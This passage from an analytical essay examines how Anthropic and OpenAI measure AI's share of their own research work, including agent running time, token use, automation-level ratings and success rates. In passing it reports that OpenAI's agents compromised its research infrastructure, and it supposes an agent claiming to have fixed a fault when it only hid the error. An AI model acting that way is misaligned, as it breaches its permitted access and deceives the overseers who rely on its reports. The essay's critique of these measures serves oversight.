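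The jump from 8 to 45 is more puzzling. Code per engineer had taken about a year and a half to reach 8 times the 2024 level. To reach 45 times that level, it would have had to grow more than fivefold between one quarter and the next.

Some of that increase could be real. Anthropic's chart already showed growth steepening in 2026, when its models began to work alone for longer, and an engineer who moves from supervising one agent to supervising ten might merge several times as much code. But the wording also changed from the "typical" engineer to the average one, and a few people can raise an average substantially. If nine engineers out of ten merged eight times as much as in 2024 and the tenth merged 378 times as much, the average would be 45 times. No company is likely to be that lopsided, but a milder imbalance could account for part of the increase.

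The amount of code per head also depends on who is counted. Anthropic's chart in the June report shows code per person, while the filings give code per engineer. Staff outside engineering can now write software with Claude. If the total includes their code but the headcount leaves them out, code per engineer rises even when no engineer has done anything differently.

A single large job could also raise the average a lot. Agents can rewrite an old part of a codebase in days, and such a project might add more lines in one quarter than the engineers who ordered it had written in a year. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the median alongside the average.

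The filings deserve more trust than a podcast because a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors, but they are still the company's own account. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, carries the standard notice that the US securities regulator has not judged its accuracy. Montoro reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that third parties have not independently verified several of its operating metrics. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later, and Europa Press found the same 90% and 45-fold figures in it.

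### Reasons to overstate and reasons to understate

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all sell coding tools, so executives who say that AI writes most of their company's code are also recommending a product. TechSpot compares the industry's statements to a fight over bragging rights, and adds that companies seem willing to accept the bad publicity from layoffs. Asked about layoffs, Rao said Anthropic had hired many more people because Claude made each of them more productive.

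Redwood Research notes that Amodei also stood to gain if people believed that his prediction had come true or that AI was progressing quickly.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. On 1 June 2026, it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus (Anthropic, 2026), and within days it published the report with the 80% and eightfold figures. In *Anthropic*, a 9 June analysis for the financial data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) asked what the final prospectus would have to show to justify a $965 billion valuation.

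In October, Anthropic told investors that the 45-fold growth in code showed that Claude amplifies its employees' work. According to Montoro, it also said that the cycle in which each Claude model helps build the next makes models cheaper to train and run, and called this one of the largest structural advantages a frontier developer can have. Anthropic calls this cycle "closing the loop". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes it as the company's core business plan and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors who believe in that plan will want to see AI do more of the work every quarter.

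The June report doesn't fit this motive very well. Anthropic had two figures for the AI-written share and led with the lower one. It also warned that the eightfold growth overstates the gain in productivity, but the introduction gives the figure without this warning, which appears only well into the main text.

Companies also have reasons to keep their figures low. High figures can attract regulators and bring a company closer to thresholds in its own safety policy. Anthropic's policy defines a level of "dramatically accelerated" progress attributable to AI. Europa Press reports that the company said in the amended filing that it might reach this level imminently, based on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models rather than current ones. It also warned that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

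That warning is hard to interpret. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger of its technology quite a lot in the original filing, so that it would sound like a normal company. But companies list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, which gives them a reason to mention a threshold they may never cross.

These pressures mostly affect different numbers. Reporting a high share of AI-written code helps a company sell its tools and stock. Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast AI progresses, regardless of who writes the code, and the reasons for caution apply mainly to estimates of research acceleration. A company acting in its own interest would therefore give generous figures for the share of AI-written code and cautious estimates of acceleration.

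## Internal records of agents, computing and experiments

Counts of code cover only the agent output that ends up in a codebase. Companies also log how long agents run, how many run at once and how many tokens they use, and some track how many experiments their staff run. OpenAI published such figures about its research staff in September and November 2026. Anthropic published its own measurements in September.

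### One agent per researcher, then two

OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this equals 24.8 hours of agent time. That is about one agent running day and night for every researcher. The average was 5.7 agent-workdays in the November report, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is 45.6 hours, or about two agents per researcher.

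| OpenAI research staff | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| The same in hours | 24.8 | 45.6 |
| Number of agents, if they ran day and night | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Median daily use at list prices | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| Heavy users' daily use at list prices | More than $7,000 (90th percentile) | Up to $23,000 |

The Rundown AI calls the 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher an elevenfold increase, which implies a starting level of about half an agent-workday, or four hours. This fits the September report, in which OpenAI says agents' total running time was still below staff working hours before June.

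Whether 3.1 agent-workdays amount to one agent running day and night depends on how OpenAI treats weekends. If it divides a full week of running time by five human workdays, the figure comes to about 18 hours per calendar day, or three-quarters of an agent running continuously. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its logs omit some agent use because the tools its staff rely on keep changing.

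The typical researcher probably runs far fewer agents than the average per researcher. In mid-August the median researcher used just over $600 of tokens a day at list prices, while each of the top tenth used more than $7,000. The mean was therefore above $940, because the top tenth contribute at least $700 to it and the next 40% at least $240. Running time is probably just as uneven. In June, staff at the 99th percentile of Codex use regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, around the time agents' total running time was only just overtaking the research staff's own hours.

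### What an hour of running time contains

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training script keeps failing. The agent starts three sub-agents and supervises them for two hours while each tries a different repair, and one of the repairs works. The four agents' running time adds up to eight hours, or one agent-workday. That total would be the same whether a good engineer would have needed an hour or a week to fix the script.

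Four of those eight hours went into repairs that failed. Those hours may still have been useful, since trying several repairs at once can produce an answer sooner. But if the company starts running ten attempts instead of three, its agent-workdays will rise steeply even if it fixes no more scripts.

Time that agents spend waiting is harder to interpret, because an agent may start an hour-long test and do nothing until the result arrives. OpenAI measured its heaviest users' activity in hours of "agent turns". A turn normally runs from a person's instruction to the agent's reply, so it probably excludes time spent waiting for a person but includes time spent waiting for a program.

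Running time also depends on how fast the model is. If OpenAI ran the same model on chips twice as fast, its agents could write the same code in roughly half the time, and agent-workdays would fall. Better models can raise the figure, because people trust them with longer jobs. The amount of useful work could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same while the figure rose from 3.1 to 5.7.

An alternative is to count the time people spend. In February, METR (2026) tried this on transcripts of staff members' sessions with coding agents. The method divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts each window once if the person typed at least one message, however many sessions they had open. Someone who steers four agents for an hour has therefore spent one hour, while a log of the agents' running time could show four. METR then divides an estimate of how long the work would have taken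 without AI by the time the person spent. The result comes closer to measuring researcher uplift, but it is only as good as that estimate.

Another approach is to estimate the size of the finished work. Epoch AI took the pull requests that 41 core contributors merged into the public Codex codebase and used language models to estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these totals as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Even these generous estimates suggest that people building a coding agent still rarely produced several people's output in a day that spring. The figures are not directly comparable with the 24.8 hours of running time in August,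 which covers other people and a later month.

OpenAI also has records of researchers' requests for technical help, which may be more informative than its running-time figures because they show human work that no longer takes place. The number of new posts has fallen in a large internal channel where researchers used to ask other teams for help. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments saw attendance drop in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI says that, as far as it knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. These records don't show how good the agents' answers are or how much time researchers spend getting them.

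### Tokens and list prices

OpenAI values its researchers' token use at the prices it charges outside customers. On this basis, the median researcher used $2,400 of tokens a day in October, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes researchers as "burning up to $23,000 a day". If that figure is again the 90th percentile, heavy use more than tripled in about two months.

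OpenAI is using its own models, so nobody pays these bills. The company instead gives up computing power that it could have used to serve customers or train other models. A list price also includes any profit the company makes on a sale. News stories and even research groups tend to blur the distinction between use and spending. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* lists a finding about "coding-agent spending", but that finding's current headline refers to "use".

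Measuring use by the price of tokens has an advantage over counting them, because a token from a large, expensive model counts for more than one from a small model. But price changes also affect the record. If researchers switch to a model that costs twice as much per token and change nothing else, their apparent use doubles.

Token counts also exaggerate the length of agents' work, because an agent typically rereads the whole history of the task at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the model reads 55,000 tokens in total over ten steps (1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 10,000) and 210,000 over twenty, nearly four times as many. However, companies usually charge less for text that the model has read before.

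Counting only the tokens that a model writes avoids this problem. By this measure, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. The paper introduces these figures by saying that "output has grown rapidly", but output tokens include text that nobody kept. The growth also started from a low base, since the median researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of the year.

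In October, Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fitted trend lines to the list-price figures. The later data agree with this pace, since the rise from $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October is two doublings. The pace can't last long, because another year of monthly doublings would bring the median researcher's usage to almost $10 million a day.

Over the same two months, average running time less than doubled. Perhaps ordinary researchers were catching up with the heaviest users, which would raise the median faster than the average. Or each hour of running time may have become more expensive because agents used larger models or processed more text. The published figures fit both explanations, which have different implications for how widely agents have spread among the staff.

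Running time and tokens are also what OpenAI sells. It repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay about its business, shortly after explaining that its pricing lets customers spend more as they find more value. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* makes a similar point about earlier usage figures, which all came from OpenAI itself. This commercial interest is a reason to doubt that heavy use proves the agents' value, but a weaker reason to doubt the totals, which OpenAI's computers record automatically.

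### Anthropic's 30,000 concurrent agents

A count of concurrent agents covers one moment, so it can differ a lot from an average over the day. The Rundown AI reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had daily peaks of at least four agents on average. These peaks include sub-agents, so a researcher who instructs one agent, which then starts three sub-agents, reaches a peak of four while managing only one conversation. Johnston and colleagues found that, among Codex users more broadly, more than 10% managed three or more agents at once at some point each week.

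Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents running at the same time in August 2026. If that number held around the clock, the agents would work 720,000 hours a day, equal to 90,000 eight-hour workdays. If it was a peak in the middle of the working day, the true total would be much lower.

The meaning of the count also depends on whether it includes agents waiting for a human reply. Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own employment reports that sessions spend about 80% of the time waiting for human input. If the 30,000 includes idle sessions at that rate, about 6,000 agents were working at any moment. If it excludes them, about 150,000 sessions might have been open. This range is rough because sub-agents take instructions from other agents and may seldom wait for a person.

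The number of agents per person depends on the size of Anthropic's technical staff. The staff numbers in this table are only illustrations.

| Technical staff | Agents each, if all 30,000 were working | Working agents each, if 80% were idle |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 15 | 3 |
| 4,000 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 6,000 | 5 | 1 |

OpenAI's average in mid-August was about one agent per researcher, running day and night. At that rate, keeping 30,000 agents working would take about 29,000 people, almost certainly far more technical staff than Anthropic had. So either Anthropic's staff used agents several times as heavily as OpenAI's, or the two companies were counting different things. Idle sessions could account for most of the gap, as could agents not tied to any one person, such as the automated reviewer that reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code.

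The larger count may still be the right one for safety, because an idle agent can keep its access to files and computers while it waits, and a company needs to know how many such agents exist. But a count that includes idle agents could be five times too high as a measure of research labour.

### Who is the author of an experiment?

If an AI company said that AI had "run" half of its experiments, it could mean several things. When the team in the earlier example tests a new mix of training text, someone proposes the mix, writes the code, launches the training runs, watches them for faults and interprets the results. An agent might do any of these tasks and leave the rest to people.

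| Step | What it involves | Closest record OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Suggesting that a new mix of text might help | Agent tokens used for deciding and designing |
| Coding | Writing the scripts that prepare the text and train the models | Agent tokens used for code, and lines changed |
| Launching | Starting the runs on the company's chips | Experiments per active experimenter, whoever launched them |
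| Watching | Spotting crashes and restarting failed runs | Agent tokens used for monitoring |
| Interpreting | Deciding whether the gain is real | Agent tokens used for analysis |

None of these records shows whether a person or an agent was responsible for a given experiment. The experiment count is an average per person, so an experiment an agent planned and ran overnight would count the same as one a researcher did by hand. The token records show which kinds of work agents take part in. In January, most of the tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August, agents were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

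Token counts, however, are a poor measure of who has the ideas. An agent can suggest doubling the amount of code in the training text in a dozen words, then need thousands of tokens to write the script that tests it. We would therefore expect planning to take up a small share of tokens even if agents proposed many of the experiments.

Interviews give some more direct evidence. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the first stage of training a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they remember correctly, agents had begun to help propose experiments as well as code them. But "helped generate" could mean anything from contributing an original idea to usefully summarising old results, and the same interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment.

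A useful count of AI-authored experiments would record who did each step, and would probably separate experiments that a person approved before launch from those that no one looked at until the results came in. Otherwise a company could report that AI had authored most of its experiments when agents had only typed the scripts and started the runs. Anthropic's ratings of who leads each task come closest to this, though they cover tasks of every kind, not individual experiments.

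### More experiments, more chips

OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with growing use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025.

If a company uses all the compute it sets aside for experiments, then:

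experiments per experimenter = compute per experimenter ÷ compute per experiment

If each experimenter has 1,000 chip-days and an average experiment takes 10, each has enough for 100 experiments. Doubling the chip-days would allow 200, whether agents or people write the code. If the supply of chips stays the same, even very fast agents can raise the count only by making experiments smaller or by using chips that would otherwise sit idle. To tell how much of OpenAI's rise in experiments came from agents, an outsider would need to know at least the compute per experimenter and the average experiment size.

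Even those numbers would not separate the contribution of agents from that of compute, because people without agents might have been too slow to use the extra chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers and compute each limit how useful the other can be. A company whose researchers become faster also has a strong reason to buy more chips for them. Some of the growth in compute may therefore result from the growth in agents, which makes the two contributions even harder to separate.

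The count also depends on definitions. A test of three text mixes at four model sizes might count as one experiment or twelve. Agents make it easy to add more combinations, so a company that counts runs would see a larger rise than one that counts research questions. "Active experimenter" presumably means someone who ran at least one experiment in the period. If 100 people run 1,000 experiments, the average per active experimenter is 10. If agents then let 50 more people run two each, the total rises to 1,100 but the average falls to about 7.

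This could matter for the November figures. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) noted from the charts that researchers' use of agents had grown by about 900% since July, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Lines of code per contributor had risen as steeply as agent use. Grendel1209 doubted that lines of code were closely enough related to productivity to show an eightfold gain, as a naive reader would assume. In addition, OpenAI counts lines changed, which usually includes deletions, so moving 1,000 lines from one file to another can count as 2,000.

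The simplest explanation for the levelling off is that the available chips limited the number of experiments. Agents may also have been doing work that doesn't require more experiments, such as checking results, or researchers may have run fewer but larger ones. Grendel1209 treats the flat line as evidence against a large acceleration of AI research. This is reasonable, but the count is an incomplete measure of progress because a team can learn more from ten well-chosen experiments than from thirty poor ones.

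OpenAI's research was also under unusual restrictions from July onwards, after the company found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Compute for reinforcement learning (the stage of training that sets a model tasks and scores its answers) fell sharply while teams adapted to a more secure environment. The restrictions changed the purpose of the experiments too. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips used for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra, OpenAI's newest class of models at the time, went to tests of safety and security improvements. A count of experiments does not distinguish these tests from experiments meant to make the model more capable.

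Records of how a company allocates its compute can show such changes. When Anthropic proposed that companies report their compute allocation, it included a snapshot of its own. It expects these numbers would shift if companies coordinated to slow down. A breakdown would help readers interpret a count of experiments only if it separated research from serving customers, and small tests from large training runs.

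On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra again after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the workloads OpenAI studied, the number of chips allocated to Astra fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that the other models had been using about three times as many chips as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A company could therefore stop more than half of the work on its most advanced models and still report nearly the same amount of compute in use.

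## Ratings of who leads each task and whether it succeeds

Lines of code, running time and experiment counts don't show who made the decisions. In June 2026, Epoch AI published ratings of how far AI had taken over each task on its list. Anthropic applied the idea to its own work three months later. OpenAI has focused on how often its agents finish tasks that researchers give them. Anthropic and OpenAI both used AI models to do the rating.

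### From AL0 to AL5

Epoch AI's ratings run from 0 to 5. Anthropic adopted the scale and labels the levels AL0 to AL5, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The definitions below are Epoch AI's. The examples are only illustrations, and all involve the same job, watching a training run for faults.

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer watches the charts and restarts the run by hand |
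| AL1, marginal | AI is handy now and then but doesn't change how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the night's logs, and the engineer checks them and decides what to do |
| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | The engineer has an agent look for the cause, then write a repair, then test it |
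| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks an agent to keep the run healthy all weekend, looks in twice and approves a restart |
| AL5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The agent keeps the run healthy and nobody looks in |

The word "leads" implies more than its definition does. The agent in the AL4 example leads its task but has no say in what the company researches. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the danger as a shift to AI that makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. AI would have that kind of influence only if it reached AL4 on the tasks in the "decide" phase.

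Whether work is rated AL4 or AL5 depends partly on company rules. A company that requires a person to approve all agent work may never report any at AL5, however capable its agents are. The work would still be rated AL4 even if an engineer approved everything without reading it.

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. Their average would also depend on how finely Epoch divided the work. It split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over the parts at very different times, and it tried to give more detail on tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. If it had divided routine coding more finely instead, coding would make up more of the list and the average would probably be higher.

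### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic started with records of its own work in July 2026, including Slack messages and other internal documents. From these it sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level, IT之家 reports. Claude then investigated how people had done the tasks and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

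Claude led 26% of the work Anthropic measured in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In August, it at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

By subtraction, more than 64% of the work was at AL3 in August, and less than 10% was below that. The 26% figure therefore depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between collaborating and leading. If a quarter of the AL3 work belonged at AL4, the correct figure would be about 42%.

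The February result is some evidence that the judge doesn't rate work as AI-led too easily. If it had wrongly rated even 5% of ordinary work as AL4, the February figure could not have been below 1%. This assumes that Anthropic used the same judge for both months. The evidence is also weaker because there was probably less work near the boundary in February, so the judge had fewer chances to make this mistake.

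The result also depends on how much weight each task gets, and IT之家's account of the method does not cover weighting. For example, a team might do 100 tasks in a month: 60 small repairs that would each take a person half an hour, 35 experiments that would take six hours each, and five planning decisions that would take twelve hours each. If AI leads all the repairs and nothing else, its share is 60% when every task counts equally, 10% when tasks are weighted by hours, and 33% when the three kinds of work count equally.

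Weighting tasks by hours is also a problem because AI changes how long people spend on them. A person might take two minutes to approve a repair that an agent leads, so if the company weights tasks by the time people now spend on them, AI-led work counts for almost nothing in the total. Weighting by the time people would have needed without AI avoids this, but someone has to estimate that time.

Records from July may also make AI's role look larger than it is, because agents record nearly everything they do, while conversations in a corridor leave nothing to sample. Some of the July work was probably done only because agents had made it easy. If Anthropic also used the July list to rate February, the February ratings may leave out kinds of work that people had stopped doing by July.

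These problems make the 26% a rough estimate, but they can't easily explain a rise from under 1% in six months. People at Anthropic had almost certainly begun giving agents whole tasks instead of pieces of them.

Some of this change seems to have reached safety research. In a week in mid-July, safety research received 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D but 12% of the compute used for AI-led R&D, according to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. AI therefore led about twice as large a share of safety research, measured by compute, as of R&D overall. People may still direct the largest training runs, which use a great deal of compute and would lower the AI-led share of other R&D, so safety researchers did not necessarily get twice as much help.

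### How often OpenAI's agents finish the job

OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results for October.

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
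| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. This gap between types of work is larger than the improvement in either row of the table.

An agent that doesn't finish a task unaided may still succeed with help. According to the summary of Udinmwen's article, agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but that figure may include tasks that an agent completed after a person corrected it once. In its September report, OpenAI also counted successes with help, and found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% that agents finished unaided would be less than half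 of all successes, so the total success rate would be above 70%. The two reports may not define success in the same way, so this calculation only roughly indicates how much the unaided and total success rates can differ.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition includes human direction, an agent can meet it while still needing corrections on most long tasks. On Epoch AI's scale, such an intern would be at AL3 or AL4, depending on how closely people directed it.

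An AI classifier decided whether each task in the September report had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change a success rate a lot. For example, if the classifier couldn't tell what happened in 30 of 100 tasks, and 32 of the other 70 succeeded, the company would report a rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. OpenAI also left points off its chart if they had fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

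The excluded tasks are also unlikely to be typical. Running a crashed script shows whether an agent has repaired it, but checking an agent's explanation of why a model got worse at mathematics may take weeks of further experiments. A success rate based on clear outcomes therefore covers mostly work that is easy to check. Models probably do best at such work, since companies can train them on tasks that a computer can score.

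Anthropic applies a similar measure to whole Claude Code sessions. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic reports that the success rate on the most open-ended problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic sorted the work by how open-ended it was, while OpenAI sorted it by length. An open-ended question can take only ten minutes, so the result doesn't show that Claude was better than OpenAI's agents.

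### Choosing a better next step than the researcher

Anthropic also tested how well Claude models decide what to do next. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on problems such as why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better idea.

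Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With only 129 cases, chance could move either result about eight percentage points up or down, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The 64% comes from moments Anthropic picked when the researcher had chosen badly, so, as the company itself says, it does not mean that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

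Combining the two results gives a rough idea of how the models would do over a whole session. If researchers took a detour at one decision in five, the AI's suggestion would be better about 29% of the time. It would be better half the time only if about two-thirds of decisions were detours. This calculation ignores the ordinary decisions between the two extremes, which neither test covered.

Even a 20% success rate against strong moves could be useful, because a researcher can ask for a suggestion and ignore it. An assistant that often notices when its user is about to waste hours would speed up research without leading it. But the researcher would have to recognise the good suggestions before knowing how the session ends.

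The judge could see that the researchers' route had been a detour, which counted against them. Nobody had tried the AI's route, which might have led to a different dead end. A fairer test would carry out both suggestions and compare the results, but it would take much more compute.

### AI as the judge of AI

In all these measurements, a company's own AI did at least part of the judging. Anthropic had Claude rate Claude's share of the work, its success in coding sessions and its research suggestions. A model might miss the same errors as the agent it is judging and accept an argument that an expert would reject. It may also rely on the agent's own account. If an agent reports that it fixed a fault when it only hid the error message, the judge has to detect the discrepancy from the records.

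In Anthropic's test on strong human moves, the judge chose the researcher's move about 80% of the time, which is evidence against the simplest kind of bias, always preferring AI suggestions. But the test covers only one of the three measurements, and judging who led a piece of work is a different skill from comparing two ideas.

A company could check the ratings directly by picking 500 tasks at random, asking the people who worked on them who had led each one, and publishing how often their answers matched the judge's. Park notes that for outsiders to rely on the index, companies would need a common method, and a third party or another company's model would have to validate the judge. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to the data behind its measurements.

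Human ratings would also contain errors, since staff may forget how much they corrected an agent or overstate their part in a success. The most informative cases would be those where the judge and the staff disagree, particularly if most of the disagreements are between AL3 and AL4.

### How delegation changes the success rate

Success rates also depend on which tasks people hand to agents. Imagine agents that succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 50%. If they learn what the agents are good at and delegate four easy tasks for every hard one, it rises to 68%:

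(0.8 × 80%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 68%

The agents are no better than before. The people have just become better at using them.

The effect can also hide progress. Suppose the agents' success rate rises to 90% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, and researchers trust them enough that four-fifths of the tasks they assign are hard. The overall success rate then falls to 42%, although the agents have improved at both kinds of task.

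OpenAI's time bands reduce this problem but don't remove it, because two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty. A change in the mix of tasks can raise the overall success rate even if agents get no better at any type of work. OpenAI's success rates were 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If agents did only these two types of work and the rates stayed fixed, the overall rate would rise from about 30% to 47% as monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks. The growth in monitoring that OpenAI reported could therefore explain part of the improvement since March.

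A shift towards easier work probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled, and the shift would have to be very large to explain that. Researchers were also giving agents more complex tasks over the year, which should have lowered the rate. OpenAI could settle the question by recalculating October's rate with March's mix of tasks.

The time bands are also uncertain, because they rest on estimates of how long a person would have taken. If these estimates are too high, some one-hour tasks fall in the two-to-four-hour band and raise its success rate. This error matters less for a trend than for a single figure, as long as the estimates are equally wrong in both months.

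A fixed test avoids the delegation effect because every model gets the same work. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The test shows how well Claude carries out a research task, but it doesn't show whether Claude can choose one, because people set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

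*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a wider test, in which AI models did tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and were graded by the standards expected of people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. This is the share of grading criteria they met, not the share of tasks they finished, and a research plan that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still be useless.

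The delegation effect distorts Anthropic's 26% less than it distorts a success rate, because its total includes work that people keep for themselves. If people delegate only easy tasks, the hard ones still count as work that AI doesn't lead. But the figure doesn't measure the quality of the work. An agent can lead a task and produce a mediocre result that a person approves, so the index and the success rates are most useful together.

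### A fully automated line of research behind a low average

AI could lead 26% of a company's work in two very different ways. It could lead about a quarter of the work on every project. Even if that quarter took no human time, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to about a third more projects. Or AI could lead all the work on a quarter of the projects and almost none on the rest. People would only need to supervise and approve the AI-led projects, so the company could add more of them until it ran out of compute or supervisors.

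Ratings by type of task can hide an even more extreme case, in which one team has fully automated its research. For example, a company might have ten teams of equal size that each go through Epoch AI's six phases. Nine teams work with AI at AL3 in every phase, while the tenth has automated all six, so its agents choose experiments, run them and act on the results by themselves. If the judge gives each phase the level at which most teams work, every phase is rated AL3, and the company reports that no part of its research is fully autonomous.

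If the judge rates individual tasks instead, the same company would report 10% at AL5. In a sample of about 15,000 tasks, even a team that did 1% of the work would contribute about 150, enough to notice. Anthropic's result of zero is therefore stronger evidence against such a team if Anthropic rated tasks one by one than if it gave each category a single level.

For safety, which work is automated would matter more than how much. Agents that improve the company's training methods by themselves would be a step towards recursive self-improvement, while agents that tidy up documentation by themselves pose little danger. A company could notice such a step early by also rating whole projects, from the first idea to the final decision, and publishing the level of its most automated project next to the average.

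## Staff surveys and controlled trials

Researcher uplift is the difference between what people get done with AI and what they would have done without it. Company records cover only what people get done with AI. In a survey, staff estimate what they would have done without it. In a controlled trial, people do some of their work without AI, and researchers measure the difference.

### What Anthropic's engineers reported in 2025

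Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

More than half also said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Within weeks of the survey, Amodei was saying that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. Both statements could be true, because coding is only part of the job and an engineer can have Claude write nearly every line and still check them all. Some respondents may also have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all. Even if Claude wrote 90% of the code, engineers had not handed over nine-tenths of their jobs.

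The staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without it. Suppose an engineer's output has risen from 100 units to 150. If 59% of the 150 involved Claude, and 27% of that is work the engineer would otherwise have skipped, about 24 units are extra. Nearly half of the reported gain would then consist of things like data dashboards and tidier code. (This treats the percentages as shares of output, though respondents may have been thinking of their time.)

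AI enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer. Anthropic recruited about half of the respondents through posts on Slack and the rest by messaging 207 people, of whom 31% replied. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* begins with a request for the respondent's name, so the answers weren't anonymous. Respondents reported their AI use a year earlier in bands of 20 percentage points, so someone who had never used AI gave the same answer as someone who had used it for a fifth of their work.

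Some staff, however, said they spent much more time on certain tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug and clean up its code.

### A median estimate of four times the output

The median estimate in Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff was much higher, at about four times the output. Anthropic says it asked them to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

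In the system card for that model, Anthropic gave a geometric mean of about four and said the answers varied widely. A geometric mean reduces the influence of a few very large answers. For example, the ordinary average of 2, 2 and 16 is 6.7, but the geometric mean is 4. The result would still be too high if most people overestimated.

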